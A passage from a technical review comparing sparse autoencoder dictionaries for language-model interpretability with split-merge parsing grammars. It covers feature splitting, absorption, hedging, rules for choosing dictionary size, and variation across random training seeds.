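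Suppose A is "in French" and B is "about football", and each independently has a probability of 0.2. They occur together 4% of the time, so the third latent reduces the average number of active latents from 0.4 to 0.36. Someone who found a latent for French football writing might well mistake it for one of the model's concepts, although it only marks where two other concepts coincide. This also weakens an apparent advantage of autoencoders over grammars. A dictionary doesn't need a separate latent for every combination of properties, but if it has latents to spare, its training objective favours the combinations anyway.

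Splitting can also happen when a single feature has several dimensions. For example, some language models represent the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Two perpendicular latents can rebuild any point on the circle if their activity can be negative. For a point halfway between their directions, their total activity is 1.41 times the vector's length, while a latent pointing straight at it needs only 1 times that length. Averaged over the circle, the total for the two latents is about 1.27 times the length. Each extra latent that points at some part of the circle therefore reduces the total activity needed.

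Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that, with a weak enough L1 penalty and at least one spare latent, the perpendicular set is never the best dictionary for such a feature. They also calculate how far splitting can go. If a single latent has to rebuild each input to within an error ε, the number of latents *N* satisfies

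```
N ≥ C × (t / ε)^(d − 1)
```

where *t* is the length of the vectors, *d* is the number of dimensions and *C* does not depend on ε. Reducing the error tenfold multiplies this minimum by 10 for a circle and by 100 for a feature with three dimensions.

Dalili and Mahdavi conclude that training drives dictionaries towards this extreme. They prove only that the perpendicular set is unstable, and use a less formal argument to extend this to the full covering. They also analyse one feature in isolation, whereas in a real dictionary the latents that cover one circle more finely are unavailable for other features. Still, training clearly pushes towards finer coverings. Each latent ends up with a stretch of the circle, and the boundaries between stretches need not mean anything. To remedy this, Dalili and Mahdavi give each latent a block of several directions and limit the number of active blocks,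 which removes the saving.

### What happens when the dictionary is too small

Making the dictionary smaller causes a different fault. Suppose it has room for only one latent in the *short* example. Pointing it along *w*₁ gives a clean S latent, which misses *w*₂ on every occurrence of *short* and so has an average squared error of 0.1. But the error is lower if the direction includes some of *w*₂:

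```
direction                   average squared error
w₁                          0.1
0.924 w₁ + 0.383 w₂         0.059     (the minimum)
```

The resulting latent stands for neither property. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. Squared reconstruction error causes it by favouring rebuilding two features imperfectly over rebuilding one perfectly. A penalty on the number of active latents can't prevent it here, because the latent is active on the same 30% of words either way.

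In their small simulations, ordinary correlation between two features was enough to cause hedging, even without a hierarchy, although a strong L1 penalty prevented it when the correlation was weak. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the feature that lacked its own latent.

To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, part of their directions should shift to the new ones. They therefore measured how much further the old directions moved along the new latents than along random ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case they added a single latent, which responded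 to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to the *rel* attribute, which web pages use for such links.

A plain grammar does something similar when it averages over subject and object noun phrases. Splitting fixes this in both kinds of model, but in an autoencoder the extra latents also make absorption possible. Chanin and colleagues find that hedging gets worse as dictionaries shrink and absorption gets worse as they grow.

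### Which dictionaries are stable

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives several of these faults from one analysis. It asks which dictionaries are stable under the L1 objective, meaning that no small change lowers the loss. For two latents whose directions form an angle θ, the condition is that

```
−cos θ  lies within the range of  z / mean(z) − 1
```

where *z* is the activity of one latent on the inputs where the other is inactive, and mean(*z*) is its average over all inputs. (The formula assumes that each latent is sometimes inactive, and the condition has to hold both ways round.)

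In the dictionary with separate latents, the *short* latent is never active while the S latent is inactive. The range is then the single value −1, so stability would require cos θ to be 1, which means identical directions. The two directions are perpendicular, so the dictionary is unstable. After absorption, the *short* latent has an activity of √2 on *short*, where the S latent is now inactive. Its activity averages 0.14 over all words, so the range runs from −1 to 9, which includes the required value of −0.71.

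The same reasoning applies to any latent that is active only while another is active. For example, if "Labrador" is active only when "dog" is, the pair is unstable at every angle. Feature splitting, which replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed, is a stable alternative. So is absorption, which keeps "dog" but makes it inactive on Labradors. Dorrell notes that absorption is also a form of splitting, with "none of the other breeds" as one of the categories. If the dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "Labrador" latent, the analysis predicts hedging.

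Splitting has no natural end either. Adding a latent can lower the loss as long as some input's reconstruction error exceeds a threshold set by the penalty. With enough latents, the best dictionary has one latent for every distinct direction in the data. At least for autoencoders trained with this objective, this is hard to reconcile with Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that ever larger dictionaries approach an ideal set of features.

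Dorrell tested the stability condition on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Among 3,700 latents, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated it on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared on French, German and computer code, where some latents were active only when another was. The theory assumes that the autoencoder finds the best possible activities for each input, which a simple encoder may not do, and passing the test doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is optimal. Even so, a dictionary without nested latents is no evidence that the network lacks nested features, because the objective would remove such latents anyway.

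A strong enough penalty can have the opposite effect and leave only the general latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens for a family such as fruit, with *k* members active at once. Each member's direction is a shared part of length 1 plus a part of its own of length α. Using *k* specific latents costs λ*k*, where λ is now the charge per active latent. Using only the shared direction costs λ plus an error of α²*k*. The general latent is therefore cheaper when

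```
λ ≥ α² × k / (k − 1)
```

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active members and about 0.31 for five. When only one member is active at a time, there is no threshold, because a specific latent carries the same penalty as the general one and makes no error. In simulations with TopK autoencoders, the switch happened roughly where the formula predicted in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome "absorption", though here the general latent replaces the specific ones.

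### Rules for when a split should stand

Since the training objective can't be relied on to stop splitting, several researchers have proposed other criteria. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose description length, the number of bits needed to send the latents' activities to someone who already has the dictionary. If *L*₀ latents are active out of *D*, and each activity takes *B* bits, a rough upper bound is

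```
description length ≤ L₀ × (B + log₂ D)
```

The logarithm is the cost of saying which latent is active, so a larger dictionary makes every active latent more expensive. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits for each activity, the bound is 1,405 bits per word or word fragment. Sending the model's 768 original values takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible stretch of 128 fragments. Only one would be active at a time, but naming it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but that figure comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.)

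For latents that are simply on or off, the cost is the sum of their entropies, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). A latent for "A and B together" is then worth having only if

```
H(p(A) − p(AB)) + H(p(B) − p(AB)) + H(p(AB))  <  H(p(A)) + H(p(B))
```

where *p*(AB) is the probability that both occur. For French and football, the left side is 1.51 bits and the right side 1.44, so this rule rejects the split that sparsity favours. If the two became more strongly associated and coincided about 9% of the time instead of 4%, the rule would accept it. This is a sensible place for a boundary, since a combination that occurs much more often than chance is more likely to be a category of its own.

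The rule does not prevent absorption, though. In the *short* example, separate latents take H(0.3) + H(0.1) = 1.35 bits, while the absorbed version takes H(0.2) + H(0.1) = 1.19. Keeping the general latent gives a shorter description only with a different code, which first encodes whether the word starts with S and, only if it does, whether it is *short*. That code takes 1.16 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues prove that such a code is always shorter than one with mutually exclusive latents, but an ordinary autoencoder does not order its latents this way.

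They applied the rule to images of handwritten digits by training many autoencoders with the same reconstruction error and choosing the one with the shortest description. Its latents resembled pen strokes, while the latents of sparser autoencoders looked like whole digits and the latents of denser ones looked like small fragments. This is encouraging, but strokes are an easy case to judge by eye, and choosing an autoencoder this way requires training all the candidates.

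The penalty also works differently from the one in Stolcke and Omohundro's grammars, where the prior penalizes each category once, so its influence fades as the data grow. In the autoencoder's description length, the dictionary is also sent only once, and the influence of those bits fades in the same way, but identifying the active latents takes bits on every input. More data therefore doesn't by itself justify a finer dictionary.

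Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, have a rule that looks more like the grammar's. It applies to clusters of a language model's possible answers to one prompt, not to latents. Each answer has one description based on its meaning and another based on which internal features contributed to it. The program starts with a single cluster and splits cluster *k* in two if

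```
βₑ × ΔDₑ + βₐ × ΔDₐ  >  Pₖ × H(α)
```

The left side is the reduction in error, measured separately for meaning (ΔDₑ) and for internal features (ΔDₐ), with weights βₑ and βₐ. On the right, *P*ₖ is the cluster's share of the total probability and α is the fraction of that share that goes to one of the two parts. For a cluster with 20% of the probability, the weighted reduction in error has to reach 0.2 bits for an even split and about 0.09 bits for a 90:10 split. A companion rule, called junk, dissolves a cluster when the saving in bits exceeds the added error, then reassigns its members. After each round of splits and removals, the program reassigns the answers and recomputes the cluster centres.

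The number of clusters thus depends on the data, whereas Petrov and colleagues always undid half of the splits. But it also depends on the weights, and raising them produces more clusters. Cho and colleagues report a lower combined error than standard clustering in 94% of settings with a comparable number of clusters. This shows that the procedure minimizes its own objective well, but it is weaker evidence about whether its clusters are the right ones.

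Jin and colleagues try to prevent the faults during training. Their argument is that a sparsity penalty considers one input at a time, so nothing encourages the autoencoder to use the same latent for the same feature every time. They add a penalty calculated over a whole batch of inputs. For each latent it finds the latent with the most similar direction, and charges

```
ρ² × (‖Z₁‖ + ‖Z₂‖)
```

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative, and ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of a latent's squared activities over the batch. Take 100 words in the proportions of the *short* example. The bracket is √30 + √10 = 8.64 for separate latents and √20 + √20 = 8.94 after absorption, so the preference is reversed. Separate latents also have perpendicular directions, so ρ is zero and they pay nothing, while the absorbed pair pays half of 8.94.

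Discouraging absorption depends more on the similarity factor ρ² than the theory of Jin and colleagues suggests. The bracket alone is lowest, at 8.26, when absorption is about 41% complete. Jin and colleagues give the condition for the bracket to discourage further absorption, and it held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they examined. At the typical ratio they measured between the general feature's activity and the specific one's, the bracket begins to discourage absorption only once absorption is about 10% complete. Before that point, any discouragement has to come from ρ², which could be weak in the cases that matter. The *short* latent in Gemma had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, and if it was as dissimilar to the S latent itself, ρ² would be about 0.01.

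In tests on Gemma-2-2B, the penalty nevertheless reduced both splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Jin and colleagues chose the strongest setting for which this was true. They warn that the penalty may also suppress distinct features that happen to have similar directions.

The last proposal leaves the autoencoder as it is and merges latents afterwards. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) argue that latents are best understood as themes that mix to make up a document. They estimate which words go with each latent, represent the latent by the average of those words' vectors, and group these averages into as many topics as the user wants. This suits their purpose of surveying large collections of texts and images, and changing the number of topics requires no new training. But similar words don't imply a similar role in the network. Grouping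 by word vectors would probably put a latent for *short* with *long* and *brief*, and not with the S latent whose role it has taken over.

### How these compare with the merge loss

| Rule | What it removes | Retraining | Charge for an extra category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar merge loss | The split between two sibling subcategories, whose statistics it pools | In the next cycle | None; a fixed share of splits goes |
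| Description length | Whole dictionaries that lose the comparison | A full training run for each candidate | More bits for every active latent |
| Rate-distortion clustering | A cluster, whose members move elsewhere | Clusters only, after each round | Bits, depending on the cluster's share |
| Cross-sample penalty | Nothing directly; it shifts activity between latents | Trained with the penalty throughout | None as such; a charge for activity in similar latents |
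| Merging into topics | Nothing; it groups latents for the reader | None | None; the user picks the number |

For a grammar, the merge loss estimates with little computation how much fit would be lost if two units became one. No rule in the table does this for a trained autoencoder. The *short* example suggests why such a merge would be less useful in an autoencoder. Joining the S latent and the *short* latent and then refitting gives the single hedging latent described above. It is active on every word that starts with S, so the exception is gone, but its direction is a mixture and the error rises from zero to 0.059. Grouping latents while keeping their separate directions, as Girrbach and Akata do, avoids this added error.

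### Why a treebank label prevents absorption, and where it doesn't

Absorption has no direct counterpart in grammars trained on a treebank. Splitting only adds an index to the annotators' label, so a phrase in NP-7 is always an NP. Every node also has exactly one subcategory, however specific, and the likelihood does not reward leaving a general category inactive.

We can test this by turning the *short* example into a grammar. Suppose a category A covers 30% of nodes, and a third of those have some special property. If the grammar splits A to mark that property, A-1 covers 20% of nodes and A-2 covers 10%. These are the same proportions as in the absorbed dictionary, again with one unit per case. So the treebank allows this arrangement but makes it harmless, because all of these nodes still carry the letter A and anyone can recover the general category by dropping the index.

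That protection covers only the categories that the annotators marked. "Subject noun phrase" is also a general category, but the plain label NP doesn't record it. Suppose NP-1 covers most subjects and NP-2 covers subject pronouns. Someone who labeled NP-1 "subjects" after looking at common examples would be wrong about every subject pronoun, just as the label "starts with S" is wrong about *short*. In an actual case, Petrov and colleagues' grammar puts the determiners *The* and *the* in different subcategories, so someone who labeled the lower-case subcategory "definite articles" would miss those at the start of sentences.

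However, the exclusion is built into a grammar, whereas in an autoencoder the sparsity penalty causes it, so supplying the missing label would not be enough to fix an autoencoder. Keeping the S latent fully active on *short* raises the average number of active latents from 0.3 back to 0.4, and training will keep undoing this unless the autoencoder's design or an added penalty prevents it.

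## Experiments that vary the number of categories

Neither training objective determines how many categories a model should have, so researchers have trained models of several sizes and compared them by other measures. These comparisons gave a fairly clear answer for grammars, but for dictionaries the answer has depended on the measure.

### Up to 64 subcategories per category

Matsuzaki and colleagues gave every category the same number of subcategories, trying 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and accuracy rose with the number. They also tried four ways of breaking long rules into rules with two children, but the choice affected accuracy much less. Grammars with similar numbers of parameters scored about the same, except for some of the smallest. With 16 subcategories they reached an F1 of 86.6%. They saw no sign that this was the limit and expected larger grammars to do better.

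Petrov and colleagues started with a weaker grammar, which had a precision of 65.8% and a recall of 59.8% on development sentences, for an F1 of about 63%. An ordinary treebank grammar scores about ten points higher, because theirs breaks long rules into steps that keep no record of the earlier children. They then compared their staged training with direct training, which starts with all the subcategories at once.

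| Subcategories per category | F1, direct training | F1, staged training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| 16 | 87.3% | 88.4% |

The two methods are identical at two subcategories, and the gap between them widens as the number grows. Petrov and colleagues expected this, since more subcategories can interact in more ways. A disappointing score for a large grammar therefore doesn't prove that the grammar has too many categories, because training may have failed to find a good grammar of that size.

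Merging did not reduce accuracy, and after five rounds it raised F1 by 1.1 points. After six rounds, it left 1,043 subcategories instead of 6,273, so five-sixths of the subcategories that uniform splitting would have produced were unnecessary for parsing.

The best grammar reached an F1 of 90.2% on test sentences of up to 40 words and made 27% fewer errors than Matsuzaki and colleagues' grammar. It matched or beat the leading parsers that attach a phrase's main word to its label. A much smaller grammar, with 147 symbols, reached 78%.

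### Where the subcategories went

No category can have more than 64 subcategories after six rounds. Some came close to the limit, while others never divided at all:

| Category | Subcategories after six rounds |
|---|---|
| Singular proper nouns | 62 |
| Adjectives | 58 |
| Plural common nouns | 57 |
| Singular common nouns | 56 |
| Past participles | 49 |
| Noun phrases | 37 |
| Verb phrases | 32 |
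| Prepositions and subordinating conjunctions | 27 |
| Determiners | 17 |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 7 |
| Personal pronouns | 4 |
| Comma | 1 |

Four of the 45 part-of-speech tags, those for adjectives and three kinds of noun, account for 233 of the 641 tag subcategories. Twelve tags and 7 of the 27 phrase types ended with a single category.

Frequency only partly explains the ranking. The comma is common but ended up with one subcategory, and determiners are very common but have about a third as many subcategories as past participles. Frequency matters because the merge loss combines the effect of a merge over every occurrence of a category, so it tends to be small for a rare category even when the split is useful. Foreign words and interjections, which are rare in financial news, ended up with one subcategory each. A category seems to need both many examples and variety among them to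 end up with many subcategories.

These figures also show that no single number of subcategories suits every category. After four rounds, when the limit was 16, proper nouns and plural common nouns had already reached it. By the likelihood criterion, the 16 subcategories that Matsuzaki and colleagues gave every category were therefore too few for these nouns, while the comma needed only one.

### The seventh round

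The 2006 experiments didn't find the point where further splitting does harm. Huang, Harper and Petrov (2010), in *Self-training with Products of Latent Variable Grammars*, went one round further. They trained ten grammars from different random starts and scored them after six and seven rounds on about 1,700 development sentences.

They also trained grammars on the treebank's 39,800 trees plus the trees a parser produced for about 177,000 unannotated news sentences. The parser used the best single grammar in one version and ten grammars together in another.

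| Training data | Average F1, six rounds | Average F1, seven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank only | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| Plus trees from one grammar | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| Plus trees from ten grammars | 91.4% | 91.7% |

With the treebank as the only training data, the seventh round lowered accuracy on held-out sentences, even though the fit to the training sentences kept improving. This oversplitting can be detected only on held-out sentences. The drop is small, but the best of the ten grammars fell by 0.4 points, the same as the average.

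The same seventh round helped when the extra trees were included. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in transcripts of broadcast news. The extra trees contained no new human judgments, and some were wrong, but they gave each subcategory more examples. Whether a grammar is oversplit therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the categories, much as in Stolcke and Omohundro's example with strings of *a* and *b*. A subcategory that makes a parser less accurate when it is trained on 40,000 sentences may improve it when it is trained on 200,000.

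### Dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents

Bricken and colleagues saw a base64 latent split into three, and later into many, and this became the standard example of feature splitting. Their smaller dictionaries also had latents for mathematical text in general, while their larger ones had latents for particular kinds of mathematics. By contrast, later work on a much larger language model found that a bigger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent at all.

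To separate the two effects, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the size each time. Five of the eight are shown here:

| Dictionary size | Active latents per input | Squared error | Share of the layer's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
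| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last column gives the share of the layer's usual benefit to the model's predictions that remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activity. The returns diminish, from an 18% reduction in error for the first doubling to 6% for the last. But the error never rises, whereas a parser's errors rose in the seventh round.

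The supply of data is probably one reason. The treebank's training sections have about 950,000 words, so each of Petrov and colleagues' 641 tag subcategories had about 1,500 examples on average. Leask and colleagues trained on 300 million words and word fragments, and even in their largest dictionary the average latent was active on about 134,000 of them. Experimenters can also produce more activity by running the language model on more text, whereas new treebank trees need annotators. A shortage of data therefore limits dictionaries much less than it limited grammars, at least at these sizes.

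### New information or finer restatement

An autoencoder's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a latent from one dictionary can be added to the sum of another. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. Suppose the language model's activity contains a direction at strength 1. If a small dictionary misses that direction, adding a latent that supplies it reduces the squared error from 1 to 0. If the small dictionary already reconstructs the direction, the added latent raises the total to 2, and the error rises from 0 to 1. The change in error therefore indicates whether the latent adds new information or repeats what the small dictionary already captures.

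Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they sorted the larger dictionary's latents by how similar their directions were to those in the small dictionary. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the small dictionary usually reduced the error when inserted one at a time, while more similar ones usually increased it. They called the first group "novel" latents and the second "reconstruction" latents.

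Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the 768-latent dictionary. Between two dictionaries of the same size, about 6% were novel, so most of the novelty came from the larger size. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Moving to the full larger dictionary reduced it by 18%, so new information accounted for roughly half of the improvement. The other half came from replacing groups of old latents with their finer counterparts, which almost always reduced the number of active latents too.

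One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was higher than the larger one's by 0.48 where this latent was inactive and by 0.77 where it was active, as one would expect if the smaller dictionary had no latent for the phrase.

The exact shares depend on the threshold, which Leask and colleagues had to lower from 0.7 to 0.4 for two dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B. The general finding still held there, and it marks a real difference between dictionaries and grammars. In a treebank every word and phrase already has a category, so splitting can only divide existing categories. A dictionary that grows also covers things it used to leave out, and counting its latents doesn't distinguish this new coverage from splitting.

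### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once. This is consistent with a sparsity penalty favouring combined latents, such as one for French writing about football, but not with one broad latent dividing into narrow ones.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions in one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into parts for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary about the size of the meta-SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced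 each part with its nearest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

As a check, a language model read the descriptions of a latent's parts and tried to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong candidates were random latents, so a rough description would often have been enough to pick out the right one.

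The experiment is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries can be split into parts, which would not be the case if larger dictionaries approached an ideal set of basic features. It is less certain whether the parts are more basic than the latents. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes the Einstein latent may lie outside its list of parts. The second autoencoder also favours sparse descriptions, like the first, and may have some of the same faults. And the language model may still use a direction as a whole even if it can be written as "scientist plus Germany plus fame".

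### Eight measures at three sizes

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, and evaluated them on eight measures. Their main results are for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

For every design, larger dictionaries preserved more of the language model's performance, and their latents scored higher on automated interpretation, in which a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict where it is active.

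Other measures got worse as the dictionary grew. One test uses a classifier trained to recognize people's professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated, so the classifier relies partly on gender. The test sets the latents most related to gender to zero and measures how much the classifier improves at recognizing professions. With 20 latents set to zero, most designs did worse at larger dictionary sizes. Absorption also increased with dictionary size.

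Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries did worse because of feature splitting. If a large dictionary spreads gender over many narrow latents, removing 20 of them leaves much of the gender information in place. Twenty latents are also a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but that can't fully explain the result, because larger dictionaries still did worse when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents removed from 5 to 500.

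The exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which uses nested sets of latents and has to reconstruct its input at several dictionary sizes at once. Its score for removing unwanted correlations generally rose with size, although its reconstructions were slightly worse than those of the best designs. So the decline isn't an inevitable result of having more latents.

Some of the decline could come from too little training, because every autoencoder trained on the same 500 million words and word fragments, which left fewer examples for each latent in the large dictionaries. Most scores had nearly levelled off after a tenth of that data, but Karvonen and colleagues checked this only at 16,000 latents. The Matryoshka design's advantage in removing correlations disappeared in a smaller language model, Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender less clearly.

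### Probing against simple baselines

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text, such as whether a headline made the front page, from a language model's activity. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they picked the latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on those. The other probes used the language model's activity directly.

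Dictionary size made almost no difference between about 16,000 and a million latents, though smaller dictionaries gave slightly better probes when averaged over everything else. The number of latents active at once mattered more, and denser autoencoders gave better probes.

The more important comparison was with the simple probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding autoencoder probes to five standard methods would improve results. On each dataset they chose the method that did best on validation data, then tested it on new examples. They chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also gave no average benefit when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

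Autoencoder probes that could use every word of a text beat baselines limited to the last word on 19.6% of datasets. When the baselines could also use every word, the figure fell to 8.7%.

In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, a single latent identified the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Its score dropped to 0.64 when the text was translated into French. The latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. This category is too narrow for finding living rooms in any language, though it might be right for a study of English wording.

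### Looking for a stopping rule

Parser builders could choose the number of subcategories by trying several values and keeping the grammar with the best F1 on development sentences. This worked partly because everyone accepted parsing as the task, and partly because F1 ignores the subcategory indices, so splitting a category affects the score only if it changes the parses.

Reconstruction quality also doesn't depend on whether one latent or five supplied a direction. But it kept improving with dictionary size across the whole range that Leask and colleagues tried, so it can't be used to decide when to stop adding latents.

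Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee better latents when autoencoders are the same size. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares autoencoders with 4,096 latents on artificial data whose true features are known. The design with the best reconstruction recovered those features poorly, while Matryoshka autoencoders recovered them best despite poor reconstruction.

Scores that judge latents one at a time have the opposite problem, because splitting can lower them even when nothing has been lost. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes this in a test of whether single latents play a specialized role in a language model's attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier words. If several latents share a direction that one latent could have carried, each has a weaker effect, and all of them may fall below the threshold. Reporting the result as a percentage distorts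 it further, since a thousand specialized latents are 6.1% of a dictionary of 16,384 but only 3.1% of one with 32,768. A lower pass rate in a larger dictionary may therefore be weak evidence of how well it describes the network.

Probing avoids some of this by combining several latents, but the results of Kantamneni and colleagues varied so little with dictionary size that they provide almost no basis for choosing a size. Probing scores also depend on which concepts someone has thought to label. Karvonen and colleagues found the scores noisy, with little difference between dictionary sizes or designs.

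Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activity, would test more directly whether latents correspond to something the model uses. But the evidence is mixed, even apart from the question of dictionary size. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study in which autoencoders helped to find better steering directions and another in which they did worse than simpler methods. Leask and colleagues found that removing latents for one concept without disturbing other concepts generally worked less well in larger dictionaries, though not with every increase in size.

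The same difficulty affects sparsity. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tests a new design with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 32,000 latents. At both sizes, 320 active latents gave the best results on a set of probing tasks. On SAEBench, that setting was among the best but not always the best. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that no single level of sparsity suited every task. They argue against combining their measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary, which leaves dictionaries without an equivalent of F1.

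### Choosing a size for a purpose

Leask and colleagues conclude that people should try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits their task. Their probing results support this, since the relation between size and accuracy differed across datasets. The SAEBench results also support it, since a large dictionary is better for getting latents with accurate descriptions, while a small one is usually better for removing a concept by switching off a few latents.

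*Med-SegLens* (2026) compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activations they reconstruct, in models that outline structures in medical images. The smallest dictionary had broad latents that were hard to interpret, while the largest split features into fragments and had many more latents that never activated. The middle size gave the best balance. This is a sensible way to choose a size, but it relies partly on a judgment about how interpretable the latents are, and the share of inactive latents also depends on the autoencoder's training.

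The grammar results are a weaker counterexample than they seem. F1 identified the best number of subcategories only when the goal was to reproduce the treebank's trees, and even then that number changed with the amount of data. Petrov and colleagues suggest that for a grammar meant only to predict text, it could make sense to erase the treebank's labels and let training find better ones.

Choosing a dictionary size by purpose, however, requires a way to score each size on the task, which usually means labelled examples. When those are available, an ordinary probe often works at least as well as a dictionary. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right size for a given task.

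Dictionaries are more attractive when nobody has good labels for the concept of interest. Kantamneni and colleagues found such a case in a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in a dictionary of about a million responded to ungrammatical text, often including sentences that the dataset wrongly marked as grammatical. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from a quarter of the labels. Where they differed, the latent matched the vote better than probes trained on the original labels did. Ordinary logistic regression also found many of the mislabelled sentences. A benchmark that used the original labels to choose a dictionary size would have counted the latent's correct answers as errors.

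## Retraining from different random starts

Grammar training uses random numbers to add noise to newly split categories, and autoencoder training uses them to set the starting weights. If different random numbers lead to different categories or features, someone who interprets a single trained model may be describing results specific to that run.

In 2006, Petrov and colleagues described the subcategories of one randomly chosen grammar because they judged all their grammars to be very similar. After four split-merge cycles, the F1 scores of four grammars had a variance of only 0.024, and the number of subcategories in a given category typically differed by no more than one between grammars. They also argued that larger grammars vary less, because a small grammar has room for only some of the useful distinctions and chance affects which ones it learns, while a large grammar has room for all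 the important ones.

But neither measurement shows what the subcategories contain. Two grammars could each divide determiners into 12 subcategories and reach the same F1, yet group the words differently.

### Sixteen grammars from one treebank

Petrov (2010), in *Products of Random Latent Variable Grammars*, looked more closely and reached a different conclusion. Petrov trained 16 grammars for six cycles each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The number of subcategories varied considerably between grammars, especially for phrase types. For four of the grammars, Petrov also compared the sizes of the largest subcategories of noun phrases, prepositional phrases, prepositions and determiners, which differed greatly too. Different numbering can't explain the differences in size, because renumbering a subcategory doesn't change its size.

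The two extra cycles may partly explain the change of view. After four cycles, some categories had reached the limit of 16 subcategories, which left less room for the counts to vary.

Petrov notes that similarities between grammars are easy to find but differences are harder to quantify, and so compared the grammars' accuracy on two sections of the treebank. All 16 grammars scored within about a point of each other on each section. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.34, so a grammar's score on one section explained about 12% of the variation on the other. With 16 grammars, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance. The grammars also made different mistakes. Among four that Petrov examined in detail, the one with the highest F1 was the worst at quantifier phrases, such as "more than 200".

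Similar F1 scores are therefore poor evidence that two grammars have learned the same subcategories. Petrov concluded that the runs had found different but about equally good representations of the data.

### Multiplying grammars together

Petrov used these differences to build a better parser. It multiplies the probabilities that several grammars give to a tree *T* for a sentence *w*:

```
P(T | w)  ∝  P(T | w, G₁) × P(T | w, G₂) × … × P(T | w, Gₙ)
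```

Each grammar *G* is trained separately and has equal weight. A tree needs a reasonable probability under every grammar to be chosen, so any one grammar can in effect rule it out.

In one real example, two grammars disagreed about the phrase "far more expensive than direct Treasury borrowing". The second grammar wrongly added an adverb phrase inside it. These are the logarithms of their scores:

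| Analysis | First grammar | Second grammar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra phrase (correct) | −11.7 | −12.4 | −24.1 |
| With the extra phrase | −12.9 | −11.5 | −24.4 |

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the product gives the correct analysis the higher score. Adding the probabilities would give the wrong one the higher score, 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ against 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, because the highest single score dominates the sum. The product also corrected a mistake that the first grammar made elsewhere in the same sentence.

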